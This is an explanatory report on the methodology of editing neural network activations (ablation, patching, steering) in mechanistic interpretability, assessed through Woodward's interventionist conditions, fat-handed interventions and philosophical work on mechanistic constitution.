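# Ideal and fat-handed interventions on neural network activations

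## How and why researchers edit a network's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained network carries out, and much of their evidence comes from editing activations, which means deliberately overwriting or shifting some of them while the network runs. They then check whether the output changes.

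The reliability of such an experiment depends on the edit. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory explains causal claims in terms of ideal interventions. An ideal intervention on a variable X is the only thing that determines X's value, and it can affect an outcome Y only through X. A fat-handed intervention targets X but also changes other causes of Y by routes that do not pass through X, so Y may change even if X has no influence on it.

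### The transformer as a grid

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. This process can be drawn as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. At one token per word, the prompt "The capital of France is" has five columns, so its grid in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model with 28 layers, has 140 cells.

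The residual stream is the vector that runs up a column. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare the stream to an addressable memory, because components read from and write to different parts of it. Attention heads move information between columns. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of information from them to the position's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process this information within each column. The network computes its prediction of the next token from the top of the last column, here the one above "is".

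A head at layer 3 can read other columns only as they are at that layer, a constraint that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Information about France starts in the "France" column, so heads have to move it to the "is" column before the top layer. Whether an edit has any effect depends a good deal on whether it comes before or after that transfer.

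### What a vector holds

The vector in a single cell represents many features at once. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector. If d is the direction for French, the dot product of d with the activation measures how strongly the network represents French in that cell. The direction need not line up with any single neuron, which is one number in the vector.

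Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of small networks trained on synthetic data, calls this superposition. It works when features are sparse (few are active at a time), but the features interfere with each other. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane, with directions of length one set 120 degrees apart. If only the first is on, the vector's dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A later component that ignores negative values correctly detects only the first feature. If a researcher instead starts from zero and pushes the vector one unit the opposite way to try to suppress the first feature, the dot products become −1, ½ and ½, and the same component detects the second and third features as half on.

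A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to untangle such overlaps. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of learned directions plus a remainder:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + remainder

Each learned unit is called an SAE latent, and the remainder is called the reconstruction error. For any one input, only a few of the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on are above zero. On a sentence about Paris, for example, one latent might fire for France and another for cities. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) classes sparse autoencoders as correlational. An SAE learns to reproduce activations, which doesn't show whether the network uses a given latent. Testing that requires an edit, usually clamping, which fixes the latent at a chosen value.

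Ordinary inputs produce activations in only part of activation space, called the data manifold. Suppose two of the numbers in h are equal on every text, so all ordinary activations lie on the line where the two match. A researcher who sets one of them to zero and leaves the other at 5 moves the activation off the manifold, to a point that the later layers never received in training.

### Three edits

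Write h for the activation at the chosen place, which may be a whole cell of the grid, the output of one head or a single neuron. Most experiments use one of these edits:

- **Ablation** replaces h with an uninformative constant c: h → c. The constant is usually zero or the average of h over a dataset, though some researchers put in random noise.
- **Activation patching** replaces the value of h on input x with its value on another input x′: h(x) → h(x′).
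- **Steering** adds a fixed vector: h → h + αv. The vector v sets the direction and the number α the strength. A common choice of v is a mean difference, the average activation on prompts that have some property minus the average on prompts that lack it.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some researchers use "activation patching" to include ablation, or even edits closer to steering. It proposes keeping the term for interchange interventions, which replace activations computed on one input with those computed on another. This report uses the term in that narrower sense.

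Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue for patching over ablation. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the activations encode that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the statement concerns a location. Ablating them disturbs the output if any of these facts matters. Patching lets the researcher choose which facts to change. Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark and keep the language, while activations from an Italian version of the prompt do the reverse. They also note that zero has no special meaning as an activation value, and that patching tends to keep the network closer to its normal range than ablation does.

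Ablation and patching cut h off from whatever normally determines it, whereas steering shifts h but leaves it dependent on the prompt. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call the first kind of intervention structural and the second parametric. Their example of a parametric intervention is raising each subject's income by $10,000 a year, after which income still varies with education and family background. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) draws much the same distinction for networks, between "hard" interventions, such as zeroing a neuron, and "soft" ones, which replace a component's computation with a simpler function.

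### A patch, step by step

Millière and Buckner illustrate patching with two prompts that differ in one word.

1. Run the network on "The capital of France is". It predicts "Paris". Save its activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It predicts "Berlin". Record the scores, or logits, that it gives to "Berlin" and to "Paris".
3. Run the Germany prompt again. When the computation reaches a chosen cell, say the country's column at layer 4, replace the vector there with the one saved from the France prompt, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
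4. Compare the two scores with those from step 2.

Mueller and colleagues express the comparison as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the Germany prompt, z is the chosen cell, z₁ is the value the cell takes in the ordinary run and z₂ is its value from the France prompt. The "do" means the experimenter has set the value. The output measure m could be the logit of "Berlin" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose m is 6 in the ordinary run and −4 in the patched one. The indirect effect is 10, and the prediction has flipped to "Paris". If m had stayed at 6, the swap would have made no difference on this prompt.

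The researcher then repeats the procedure at other cells, or patches several together. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines a patch in general as a list of locations with a vector for each. Putting France activations into the Germany run tests whether they are sufficient to bring "Paris" back, while putting Germany activations into the France run tests whether the activations they replace were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results, because if either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one of them doesn't change the answer.

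In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) measured how the effect of a patch depends on which cell is patched. The experiments used four open models and pairs of prompts that ask the same question about different items, such as the capitals of France and Japan. In early and middle layers, patching the item's column switched the output to the other prompt's answer 90–100% of the time, while patching the last column did so about 2.4% of the time. In late layers the pattern reversed, with 88–97% success in the last column and 2–4% in the item's column. This reversal would be expected if attention heads carry information about the item to the last column partway up the network. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information, since patching only the last column in the early layers would have shown almost no effect.

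In the middle layers, the last column holds the question instead. Agarwal took that column's vector from a prompt asking for the language of Japan and put it into a prompt asking for the capital of France. At the most effective layer in each model, 79–86% of such patches produced the equivalent of "French", which answers the new question about the original country. At most 11% produced the equivalent of "Japanese". The same edit, overwriting a whole vector, therefore changes the country at one place and the question at another.

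### Why looking is not enough

An easier way to study activations is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from them. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

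An activation could track a property and correlate with the network's output without helping to produce that output. A stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* is a barometer, whose reading predicts a storm because atmospheric pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

Probing spread quickly after transformers appeared in 2017, and Mueller and colleagues recount that researchers often did not check probing results causally. Over the same period, researchers increasingly intervened on activations. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to modify a network's activations, and in 2020 Vig and colleagues popularised the approach with a method that scores neurons and attention heads by their causal importance.

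In a 2021 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, Ravfogel and colleagues used probes to guide edits to the activations of BERT, an early transformer. They wanted to find out whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it makes a verb agree with its subject. They trained probes to detect whether a word lies inside a relative clause, then pushed the vector for a masked verb to the "inside" or the "outside" side of the probes' dividing line and measured agreement errors. If errors rise with one push and fall with the other, as linguistic theory predicts, the network appears to use the boundary. That inference assumes that the push changed only the clause information in the vector.

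### The placebo problem and the fat hand

The assumption can fail even in a carefully run experiment. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a drug and they recover more often than untreated patients. Taking the drug raises its level in the body, but it also changes what the patients expect, which may help them recover. The treated patients could therefore recover more often even if the drug were inert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this placebo case to show that deliberate manipulation does not by itself establish a cause. One of Woodward's four conditions on an intervention excludes manipulations of this kind.

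Edits to a network can have the same structure. A vector meant to make text more positive might also make it more informal, and either effect could change the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that a steering vector may activate an unintended correlated feature. Agarwal also tried steering, using mean-difference vectors meant to change the question, for example from capital to language. In the middle layers these worked 62–77% of the time, compared with at most 1.5% for random directions. This makes it very unlikely that just any vector would have worked, but it doesn't show whether the vectors changed only the question.

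The term "fat-hand" for this fault comes from philosophers working on causal inference. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, credits it to Kevin Kelly and describes a chess player who reaches for one piece and knocks over others because of a fat hand. According to Scheines, the damage is "fatal to causal inference" if the intervention on X is also a direct cause of Y. If the intervention reaches Y through a third variable Z, a researcher who has measured Z can still check whether X and Y are associated among cases with the same Z. For instance, a drug trial that recorded patients' expectations could compare patients whose expectations were equal.

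The vocabulary was not quite settled. Eberhardt and Scheines apply "fat-hand" to interventions that imply correlated interventions on two variables, and exclude them from their theorems. For Scheines, an "ideal" intervention totally determines the distribution of its target, and having no direct effect on Y is a separate requirement. Here, an "ideal" intervention meets both requirements.

How cleanly a researcher can intervene on a network largely depends on what counts as X. If X is the vector h, overwriting it is about as clean as any manipulation in science, because the experimenter sets the numbers exactly and any change in the output has to flow through them. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a concept variable, such as the country or the sentiment, and a single vector carries several of those. In the example of three features in a plane, pushing against the first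 feature also turned the second feature half on. If the output depends on the second feature, that feature is Scheines's Z, and to hold it constant the experimenter must know that it is there and how to read it.

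## Checking an edit against Woodward's conditions

In Woodward's theory, a manipulation counts as an intervention only if it meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels M1 to M4. Let X be the suspected cause, Y the outcome and I the manipulation.

- M1: I is the only cause of X. It cuts every arrow into X other than I → X.
- M2: I does not cause Y by any route that avoids X.
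- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that avoids X. There is no C with both C → I and a path from C to Y around X.
- M4: I leaves every other cause of Y at the value it had, except for causes on the path I → X → Y.

Each of these conditions can fail in an ordinary experiment. M1 fails if someone pushes a barometer's needle by hand while atmospheric pressure also moves it. The placebo effect violates M2. An experimenter who checks the pressure every morning and sets the needle to match violates M3, because the needle will still predict storms without causing them. M4 fails if the nurses in a drug trial also tell the treated patients to rest. But if the drug works by lowering blood pressure, the fall in blood pressure doesn't violate any of the conditions, because it lies on the path from I through X to Y.

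M2 and M4 overlap a good deal, because a manipulation that changes another cause of Y normally affects Y through that cause. In practice, checking M4 means listing the other causes of Y and examining each one, while M2 also rules out routes that nobody has thought to list.

### Pearl's do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines interventions differently, by starting from a system of equations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* writes a small network this way:

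H₁ = f₁(input), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

The operation do(H₁ = h) deletes the equation for H₁, puts a constant in its place and leaves the other equations alone:

H₁ = h, H₂ = f₂(h), Y = f₃(f₂(h))

Pearl defines an intervention as surgical, without specifying what process could bring the change about, or whether any process could. Woodward's I is an event with its own causes and effects, so it can turn out not to have been surgical. That makes M1 to M4 more useful for judging an experiment. A researcher can write do(country = Japan) in a paper, but the notation doesn't show that the code changed only the country.

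The two approaches also lead to different measures of an effect. Pearl's is the distribution of Y once X has the chosen value. Suppose Y = 3X + U and U happens to be 10. Then do(X = 2) gives Y = 16, which mixes X's contribution with U's. The measure that goes with M1 to M4 is a difference between two settings in the same circumstances B:

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

Moving X from 1 to 2 now gives a difference of 3, whatever U is. In a non-linear system the difference can depend on B, so researchers should report the circumstances along with the result. For a neural network, these are the weights and the prompt. The indirect effect that researchers compute when they patch activations is a difference of this kind, so it may be large on one prompt and small on another.

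### When X is the whole vector

Suppose a network is given the prompt "Paris is in the country of", which it would normally complete with "France". A researcher patches the network by overwriting the residual-stream vector in the "Paris" column at layer 10 with the vector from the "Tokyo" column of another prompt, "Tokyo is a large city". The network now outputs "Japan".

Let X be the whole vector in that cell, and let Y be the network's scores for the next token. The patch then meets all four conditions by construction. The code replaces the vector the lower layers computed with the Tokyo vector, so the intervention I alone sets X (M1). It writes nowhere else, so any effect on the scores must pass through that vector (M2). The researcher runs the same prompt through the same weights with and without the patch, so neither the prompt nor the weights can explain a difference between the runs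 (M3). The lower layers and the other columns at layer 10 keep their values, and any later changes are caused by the new vector (M4).

Steering violates M1 as worded, since the steered vector still depends on the prompt. This hardly matters on any one prompt. The network is deterministic, so adding αv to h has the same result as overwriting h with h + αv.

### The case that edits are surgical

*Causal Abstraction* gives the strongest grounds for confidence in such experiments. In one sense, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because they have all its weights and functions. They can also set its variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. Researchers running a drug trial have to worry about causal routes they don't know of, whereas a network's code lists every dependency.

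The framework also covers concepts. A researcher writes a simple causal model whose variables are concepts, then proposes an alignment, which assigns each concept a set of the network's variables and a rule for translating their values into the concept's value. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if editing the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the edit and then applying it to the simple model.

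*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies this test to addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so you carry a one. In 30 + 47, you carry nothing. If a researcher sets the carry in the first sum to its value in the second, the simple model outputs 32 instead of 42. The researcher then patches the part of the network that supposedly holds the carry and checks whether the network also outputs 32. For Llama-3.1, the best alignment in the benchmark agreed with the simple model on 65% of pairs, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. These networks may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a form that the methods can't isolate.

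When a concept does correspond to a known coordinate, an edit to it can be as clean as an edit to a neuron. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with two on-off concepts, call them A and B, stored in two neurons whose axes are tilted by 20 degrees:

neuron 1 = 0.94A + 0.34B

neuron 2 = −0.34A + 0.94B

The output is 1 only if A and B are both on, which gives the neurons activations of 1.28 and 0.60. If a researcher zeroes neuron 1, translating back gives A = −0.20 and B = 0.56. This is an ideal intervention on neuron 1, but it is a fat-handed edit to A because B also loses almost half its value. A researcher who knows the tilt can instead set the neurons to 0.34 and 0.94, which sets A to 0 and leaves B at 1. The framework includes a proof that setting a coordinate this way behaves like an ordinary hard intervention in the translated system.

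The output falls from 1 to 0 under both edits, so we can't tell from the output which edit was clean. In this example we can tell from the equations, but with a trained language model nobody starts with a list of the concepts or the angles at which the network stores them.

### What researchers claim

This problem matters because researchers mostly publish claims about concepts rather than vectors. They do so because, as *Causal Abstraction* itself points out, low-level facts don't give people an understanding of why a network behaves as it does. The word "feature" makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of claim. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes means an internal component, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first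 the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. An experimenter sets the vehicle exactly and then draws a conclusion about the content.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and it mapped everyday verbs such as "encodes" onto formal causal claims, which is partly subjective. They attribute the mismatch between claims and evidence more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. They also discuss steering experiments, which add αv at different strengths. These establish that the output varies with α, but researchers often report them as evidence that the network has an honesty variable or a refusal variable. That conclusion requires v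 to correspond to a single concept the network uses, whereas v may mix several.

### When X is the country

In the Paris patch, X could also be the country in which the network places Paris. An ideal intervention on X would then have the result that *SAEBench* (2025) describes, where the network puts Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. With this choice of X, M1, M2 and M4 can each fail, although the code is the same as before.

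M1 fails if anything besides the edit helps determine the country. Suppose the prompt is "Paris, the French capital, is in the country of". The word "French" has its own column, which the patch doesn't change. Later layers then receive information about Japan from one column and about France from another, so the country they represent depends on both the edit and the prompt.

M2 fails if the patch changes the answer without going through the country variable. The Tokyo vector presumably encodes the city itself as well as facts about it. But at layer 10 the cell may hold only the city's identity, and later layers may look up the country. In that case the patch would still change the answer to "Japan", but not by changing a country variable in that cell.

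An edit may also change the output by a less obvious route, similar to the placebo effect, in which the network reacts to being disturbed and the concept plays no part. Williams and colleagues recount a debate over experiments in which Anthropic researchers injected vectors into language models and asked the models about their internal states. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the results show that models detect that some intervention has occurred, but not that they have access to its content. A reaction to disturbance alone is an unlikely explanation for an answer as specific as "Japan", but it is a more serious worry when the outcome is a drop in accuracy or a rise in refusals, which many kinds of disturbance could produce.

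M4 fails if the edit changes other concepts that affect the outcome. The Tokyo vector brings Tokyo's language, continent and time zone along with its country. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to measure this, using patches like the one above on Llama2-7B. They scored each method on two things:

- Cause: how often the patch switches the answer about the target attribute to the other city's value.
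- Isolation: how often answers about the remaining attributes stay as they were.

The final score is the average of the two. Replacing the whole vector scored 40.5% on entities held out from training, such as cities and Nobel laureates, and 39.5% on held-out prompt templates. Both scores are lower than the roughly 50% that an edit that did nothing would get, with nearly perfect isolation and almost no successful switches. The best method edited only a small learned subspace, about 4% of the dimensions, and scored 60.1% and 65.6%. On two newer models, *MIB* found much the same pattern for country, continent and language. Whole-vector patches averaged 45–53% across layers, again close to the score for doing nothing, while the best method averaged 57–75%.

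A whole-vector patch is a poor way to intervene on a single attribute. Smaller edits are better but still affect other attributes considerably. Country and language were especially hard to separate with all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried. An edit to the country that also changes the language doesn't necessarily violate M4. If the network infers the language from the country, the change in language is a downstream effect, which an ideal intervention would also produce. If the edit altered the two separately, the change in language is a side effect. The isolation score falls in both cases.

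Editing a unit that seems to represent one concept can still change others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on two language models' activations for them. Most latents predicted only one concept, but steering the top latent for a concept often shifted several other concepts. Each concept was also spread over many latents, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its best performance. Changing one latent may therefore have too little effect on the target concept, which is a problem for M1, while also altering other concepts.

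Methods that remove a concept also depend on M4. Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe to detect a property, deletes the direction the probe relies on, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. Millière and Buckner liken this to an intervention that breaks the property's links to the rest of the system and leaves the vector's other meaningful dimensions intact. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Harding's argument that the procedure can't distinguish the intended property from a confounding one. For example, if most plural nouns in the training data named animals, a probe for plurals might partly detect animals, and deleting its direction would remove some information about both.

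### When the output decides the edit

M3 is usually the easiest condition to meet. A researcher who picks the Tokyo prompt in advance and runs every test prompt with and without the patch is unlikely to violate it. The condition can fail when the decision to edit depends on the run. Suppose a researcher steers only the prompts that the model seems likely to refuse, then compares them with the unsteered prompts. Something about the prompts caused both the steering and the refusals, as in the barometer example. Running each prompt with and without steering removes this confounder.

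Choosing the edit by its results is harder to fix. Suppose a researcher tries 200 steering vectors for honesty and keeps the one that most increases honest answers. Some of the vectors may work by making the model more cautious or more formal. The network's sensitivity to those properties affects the output without going through honesty, and it also influences which vector the researcher keeps. The selection therefore favours vectors that affect the output by routes other than honesty, although it doesn't create those routes.

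Training can do the same thing on a larger scale. Distributed alignment search, one of the methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison, learns a subspace by rewarding patches that produce the desired answer. It scored 56.5% on held-out entities and 57.3% on held-out templates. The top-scoring method was a variant that also penalises changes to the other attributes during training. Testing on held-out examples, as Huang and colleagues did, guards against a subspace that works only on the training prompts, but not against one that reliably works by the wrong route, unless the test also measures the other attributes.

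### Choosing the variables

Woodward defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular Y, so the same edit can be acceptable for one outcome and not for another. For example, a patch aimed at the represented country should not directly alter the represented language if the outcome is the answer to "People in Paris speak", because the language is one of the causes of that answer. If the outcome is the answer to "Paris is in the country of", a change in the language matters only if the network uses the language to determine the country.

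The result of an edit also depends on which variables are held fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while interventions hold all the other variables "in the system of interest" fixed. Suppose Z = X and Y = 2X − 2Z. Changing X alone never changes Y, because the direct effect and the effect through Z cancel. With Z held fixed, Y changes by 2 for each unit change in X. X is therefore a direct cause of Y but has no total effect on it, and a researcher who left Z out of the system would detect neither route.

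Biologists face a related difficulty. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments on a song region in the zebra finch brain. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, but birds recover after a permanent lesion. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region does by itself. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers who edit networks work out beforehand which quantities should change, where and when, and which should stay roughly the same. Joshi and colleagues similarly want papers to name the exact quantity they estimate and the class of interventions that defines it. They add that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't.

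The Paris patch meets Woodward's conditions by construction if its target is the vector, relative to the other cells of the grid. If its target is the country, relative to the language, the continent and the identity of the city, we need evidence that it meets them. An auditor should therefore first identify which variable the edit is meant to change, and relative to which other variables.

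## Separating side effects from changes in what a concept consists of

An edit that changes a concept variable must also change activations, because the variable consists of them. Suppose a network represents which country Paris is in using a hundred of the numbers in one vector. An edit can't change the country from France to Japan without changing some of those numbers, just as a teacher can't change a class's average mark without changing at least one pupil's mark.

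Read literally, M4 forbids this, because it lets an edit change only those causes of the outcome Y that are on the path through X. The hundred numbers are causes of Y, because later layers compute with them. They aren't the same variable as the country, because many settings of the numbers could represent France. They also aren't on a path from the country to Y, because the country doesn't cause the numbers it consists of. So on this reading, every edit to a concept is fat-handed.

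M4 can't be the right standard, because no experiment on anything with parts would meet it. But a looser version should still exclude the real faults that M4 excludes, such as a patch meant to change the country that also overwrites the language.

### Wholes and parts in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science ran into this problem when trying to explain what it means for a part to belong to a mechanism. They use the term "constitution" for the relation between a whole's behaviour and the activity of its component parts. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test for constitution called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if an ideal intervention on the part changes the whole's behaviour and an ideal intervention on the whole's behaviour changes the part.

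Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, use the example of the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves at a touch. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. A researcher can work from the bottom up, by blocking the potassium channels and watching the leaves, or from the top down, by touching the leaves and measuring the potassium. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the top-down experiment can never be an ideal intervention:

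1. Suppose I causes the folding. The folding can't change unless something in the cells changes, so I makes a difference to the cells as well.
2. There are three ways this could happen: I → folding → cells, I → cells → folding, or I acting on the folding and the cells by separate routes.
3. Either of the chains would require the folding and the cell changes to be cause and effect. Most philosophers who work on mechanisms reject this, because the cell changes are part of the folding and happen at the same time.
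4. So I acts on both by separate routes, whereas an ideal intervention on the folding would have to reach the cells only through the folding.

Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, had already used the idea of fat-handed interventions to address a tension between Woodward's theory, Craver's test and the arguments against causation between levels. Romero proposes describing experiments that span two levels as fat-handed interventions. On this view, a touch is one cause that affects both the leaf and its cells, and neither level has to act on the other.

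Baumgartner and Gebharter go further and treat the fat-handedness as evidence of what the folding consists of. A single touch that changes both the folding and the potassium is weak evidence, since it might have affected two separate things. But if researchers keep finding new causes of the folding, and every one of them also changes something in those cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity makes up the folding. This conclusion is always provisional, because someone could still find a cause of folding that doesn't change the cells.

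Better technique cannot remove this kind of fat-handedness. For example, no one can fold a leaf without changing its cells. The placebo effect is different, because an experimenter can control for it by giving the control group a dummy pill.

### Woodward's exemption

Woodward responded to the problem by amending the definition of an intervention in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, a 2011 preprint of an article published in 2015. As reconstructed in Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, the new definition also allows an intervention on X to affect Y through variables related to X by definition or by supervenience. (X supervenes on some variables if it can't change unless at least one of them does.) An experimenter testing whether X causes Y doesn't have to hold these related variables fixed.

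Woodward draws an analogy with total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Trying to change the total while holding LDL and HDL fixed would be the wrong way to test its effect. He also appeals to medical practice. Researchers who test a drug don't try to hold its chemistry fixed, and nobody concludes from this that the drug has no effect. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022) adds that the lower-level change has to be consistent with the upper-level one.

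Baumgartner objects that the amended theory rests on an assumption that no experiment can test. Suppose a decision and the brain state underlying it both cause an arm to move. In a second case, only the brain state does. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to change the decision while holding the brain state fixed, which is impossible. Yet under the amended theory, the decision is a cause in both cases. Woodward answers that if no possible manipulation distinguishes the two cases, they are the same causal structure drawn in two ways.

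Baumgartner also doubts the cholesterol analogy. Total cholesterol is just LDL plus HDL, so the two kinds can't compete with it as causes, whereas many philosophers believe that mental states are more than brain states. This objection is weaker for neural networks. A researcher who defines the country as a function of certain activations, just as total cholesterol is defined as a sum, has no reason to think that the country has effects beyond those of the activations.

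Without a limit, the exemption would make the folding and the potassium release count as causes of each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore require that, for X to cause Y, some intervention can change X strictly before Y changes. In a network, the order of the layers makes this easy to check. The country at layer 10 is in the same cell as the activations it consists of, and the answer comes later.

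A more practical difficulty is that researchers have to know which activations make up the concept before they can apply the exemption. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020) argue in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* that this makes the exemption circular as a way of discovering what something consists of, because whether an intervention qualifies depends on whether the part is a constituent, which the experiment was meant to determine. Edits to activations raise the same problem. If a steering vector for honesty also makes the text more formal, a researcher could call formality part of honesty, and by that method no edit would ever have a side effect. The researcher should therefore define the concept before seeing what the edit changes.

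### Changes at the same level

Baumgartner and colleagues propose a stricter kind of intervention, which they call horizontally surgical. It may change both a whole and its parts if they change simultaneously, but it may directly change at most one part at each lower level.

Their example is an amplifier with two transistors, whose total gain comes from the gains of both. The first transistor has a working heat sink, and the second has a broken, disconnected one. Applying a voltage produces amplification and warms the working heat sink. But the heat reaches the sink through the transistor and arrives later, so the sink's warming is a downstream effect and not part of the amplification. A hammer blow that smashes the broken heat sink and the first transistor changes the gain. This doesn't show that the broken heat sink contributes to the gain, because the hammer hit two parts at the same level.

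They prove that if a horizontally surgical intervention changes both a part and the whole, the part is a constituent. Any change in the whole requires a simultaneous change in some constituent at that level. If the part weren't a constituent, the intervention must also have directly changed another part that is one. But the definition of a horizontally surgical intervention rules out directly changing two parts at the same level.

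The limit of one part per level is too strict for networks, where adding a single steering vector may change thousands of numbers at once. But the distinction between levels is still useful, and it suggests a working rule:

- An edit may change any of the activations that make up the target concept.
- If it also changes another concept at the same level, by a route that doesn't go through the target, that change is a side effect.

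In the Paris patch, the rule therefore allows the edit to change the numbers that encode the country and to make "Paris is in France" false, since that follows by definition from putting Paris in Japan. A change in the language is still a downstream effect if the network infers the language from the country, and a side effect otherwise. The same is true of a change in the continent, because a network could represent Paris as being in both Japan and Europe. Where feature directions overlap, one number may help encode both the country and the language. The rule allows the edit to change that number, but any resulting change in the language is still a side effect.

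Philosophers still disagree about constitution. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich replaced mutual manipulability with a set of matched experiments. They treat the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and its constituents as whatever lies causally between them. In the first experiment, the experimenter supplies the input while blocking the part, to see whether the output changes. In the second, the experimenter stimulates the part, to see whether the output appears. In the third, the experimenter supplies the input normally, to see whether the part becomes active. Researchers who study neural networks do much the same when they ablate a component, steer it and record its activations.

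Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that this turns constitution into ordinary causation and gives no way to show that a part is not a constituent. The first objection matters little for checking an edit, but the second is more serious because separating side effects from permitted changes requires knowing which activations are not part of the concept.

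### Two ways to make the same change

Even an edit that follows the working rule may not have a single well-defined effect. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines show why with a hypothetical version of the cholesterol case, in which LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. They also give a variant in which only total cholesterol affects heart disease. The last two columns show the probability of heart disease in each version.

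| HDL | LDL | Total | LDL harms, HDL protects | Only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose a patient starts with low levels of both LDL and HDL, and a doctor raises total cholesterol to medium. In the original version, raising LDL increases the risk from 0.4 to 0.8, while raising HDL lowers it to 0.1. Both treatments satisfy Woodward's amended definition, because LDL and HDL define the total. Both are also horizontally surgical, since each changes only one part. The effect of raising total cholesterol to medium is therefore undefined until someone specifies how to raise it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They warn that a randomised trial would return one of the possible answers, and that its results wouldn't show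 that the answer depended on the method.

In the variant, both treatments give 0.3, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. The effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still ambiguous. The same manipulation can therefore have a well-defined effect on one outcome but not on another.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for positive sentiment on film reviews. One number in the vector, h₁, tracks how much the review praises the film, and another, h₂, tracks how cheerful the writing is. The probe adds them up:

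sentiment = h₁ + h₂

Suppose also that later layers predict the star rating from the praise alone, with a score of 3h₁. Both numbers start at 1, so the sentiment is 2 and the rating score is 3. The researcher can now raise the sentiment to 4 in several ways:

- Adding (2, 0) raises the rating score from 3 to 9.
- Adding (0, 2) leaves it at 3.
- Adding (1, 1), which is the probe's own direction, raises it to 6.

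The probe gives the same output for all three edited vectors, but the later layers process them differently. If the researcher edited activations only along the probe's direction, the result would suggest that the network uses sentiment to predict the rating, when it uses only praise.

Whether this is an ambiguity or a side effect depends on how we define the concept. If sentiment consists of praise and cheerfulness, all three edits are legitimate ways to raise it. If sentiment consists only of praise, then adding (0, 2) doesn't change sentiment, and adding (1, 1) changes cheerfulness as a side effect.

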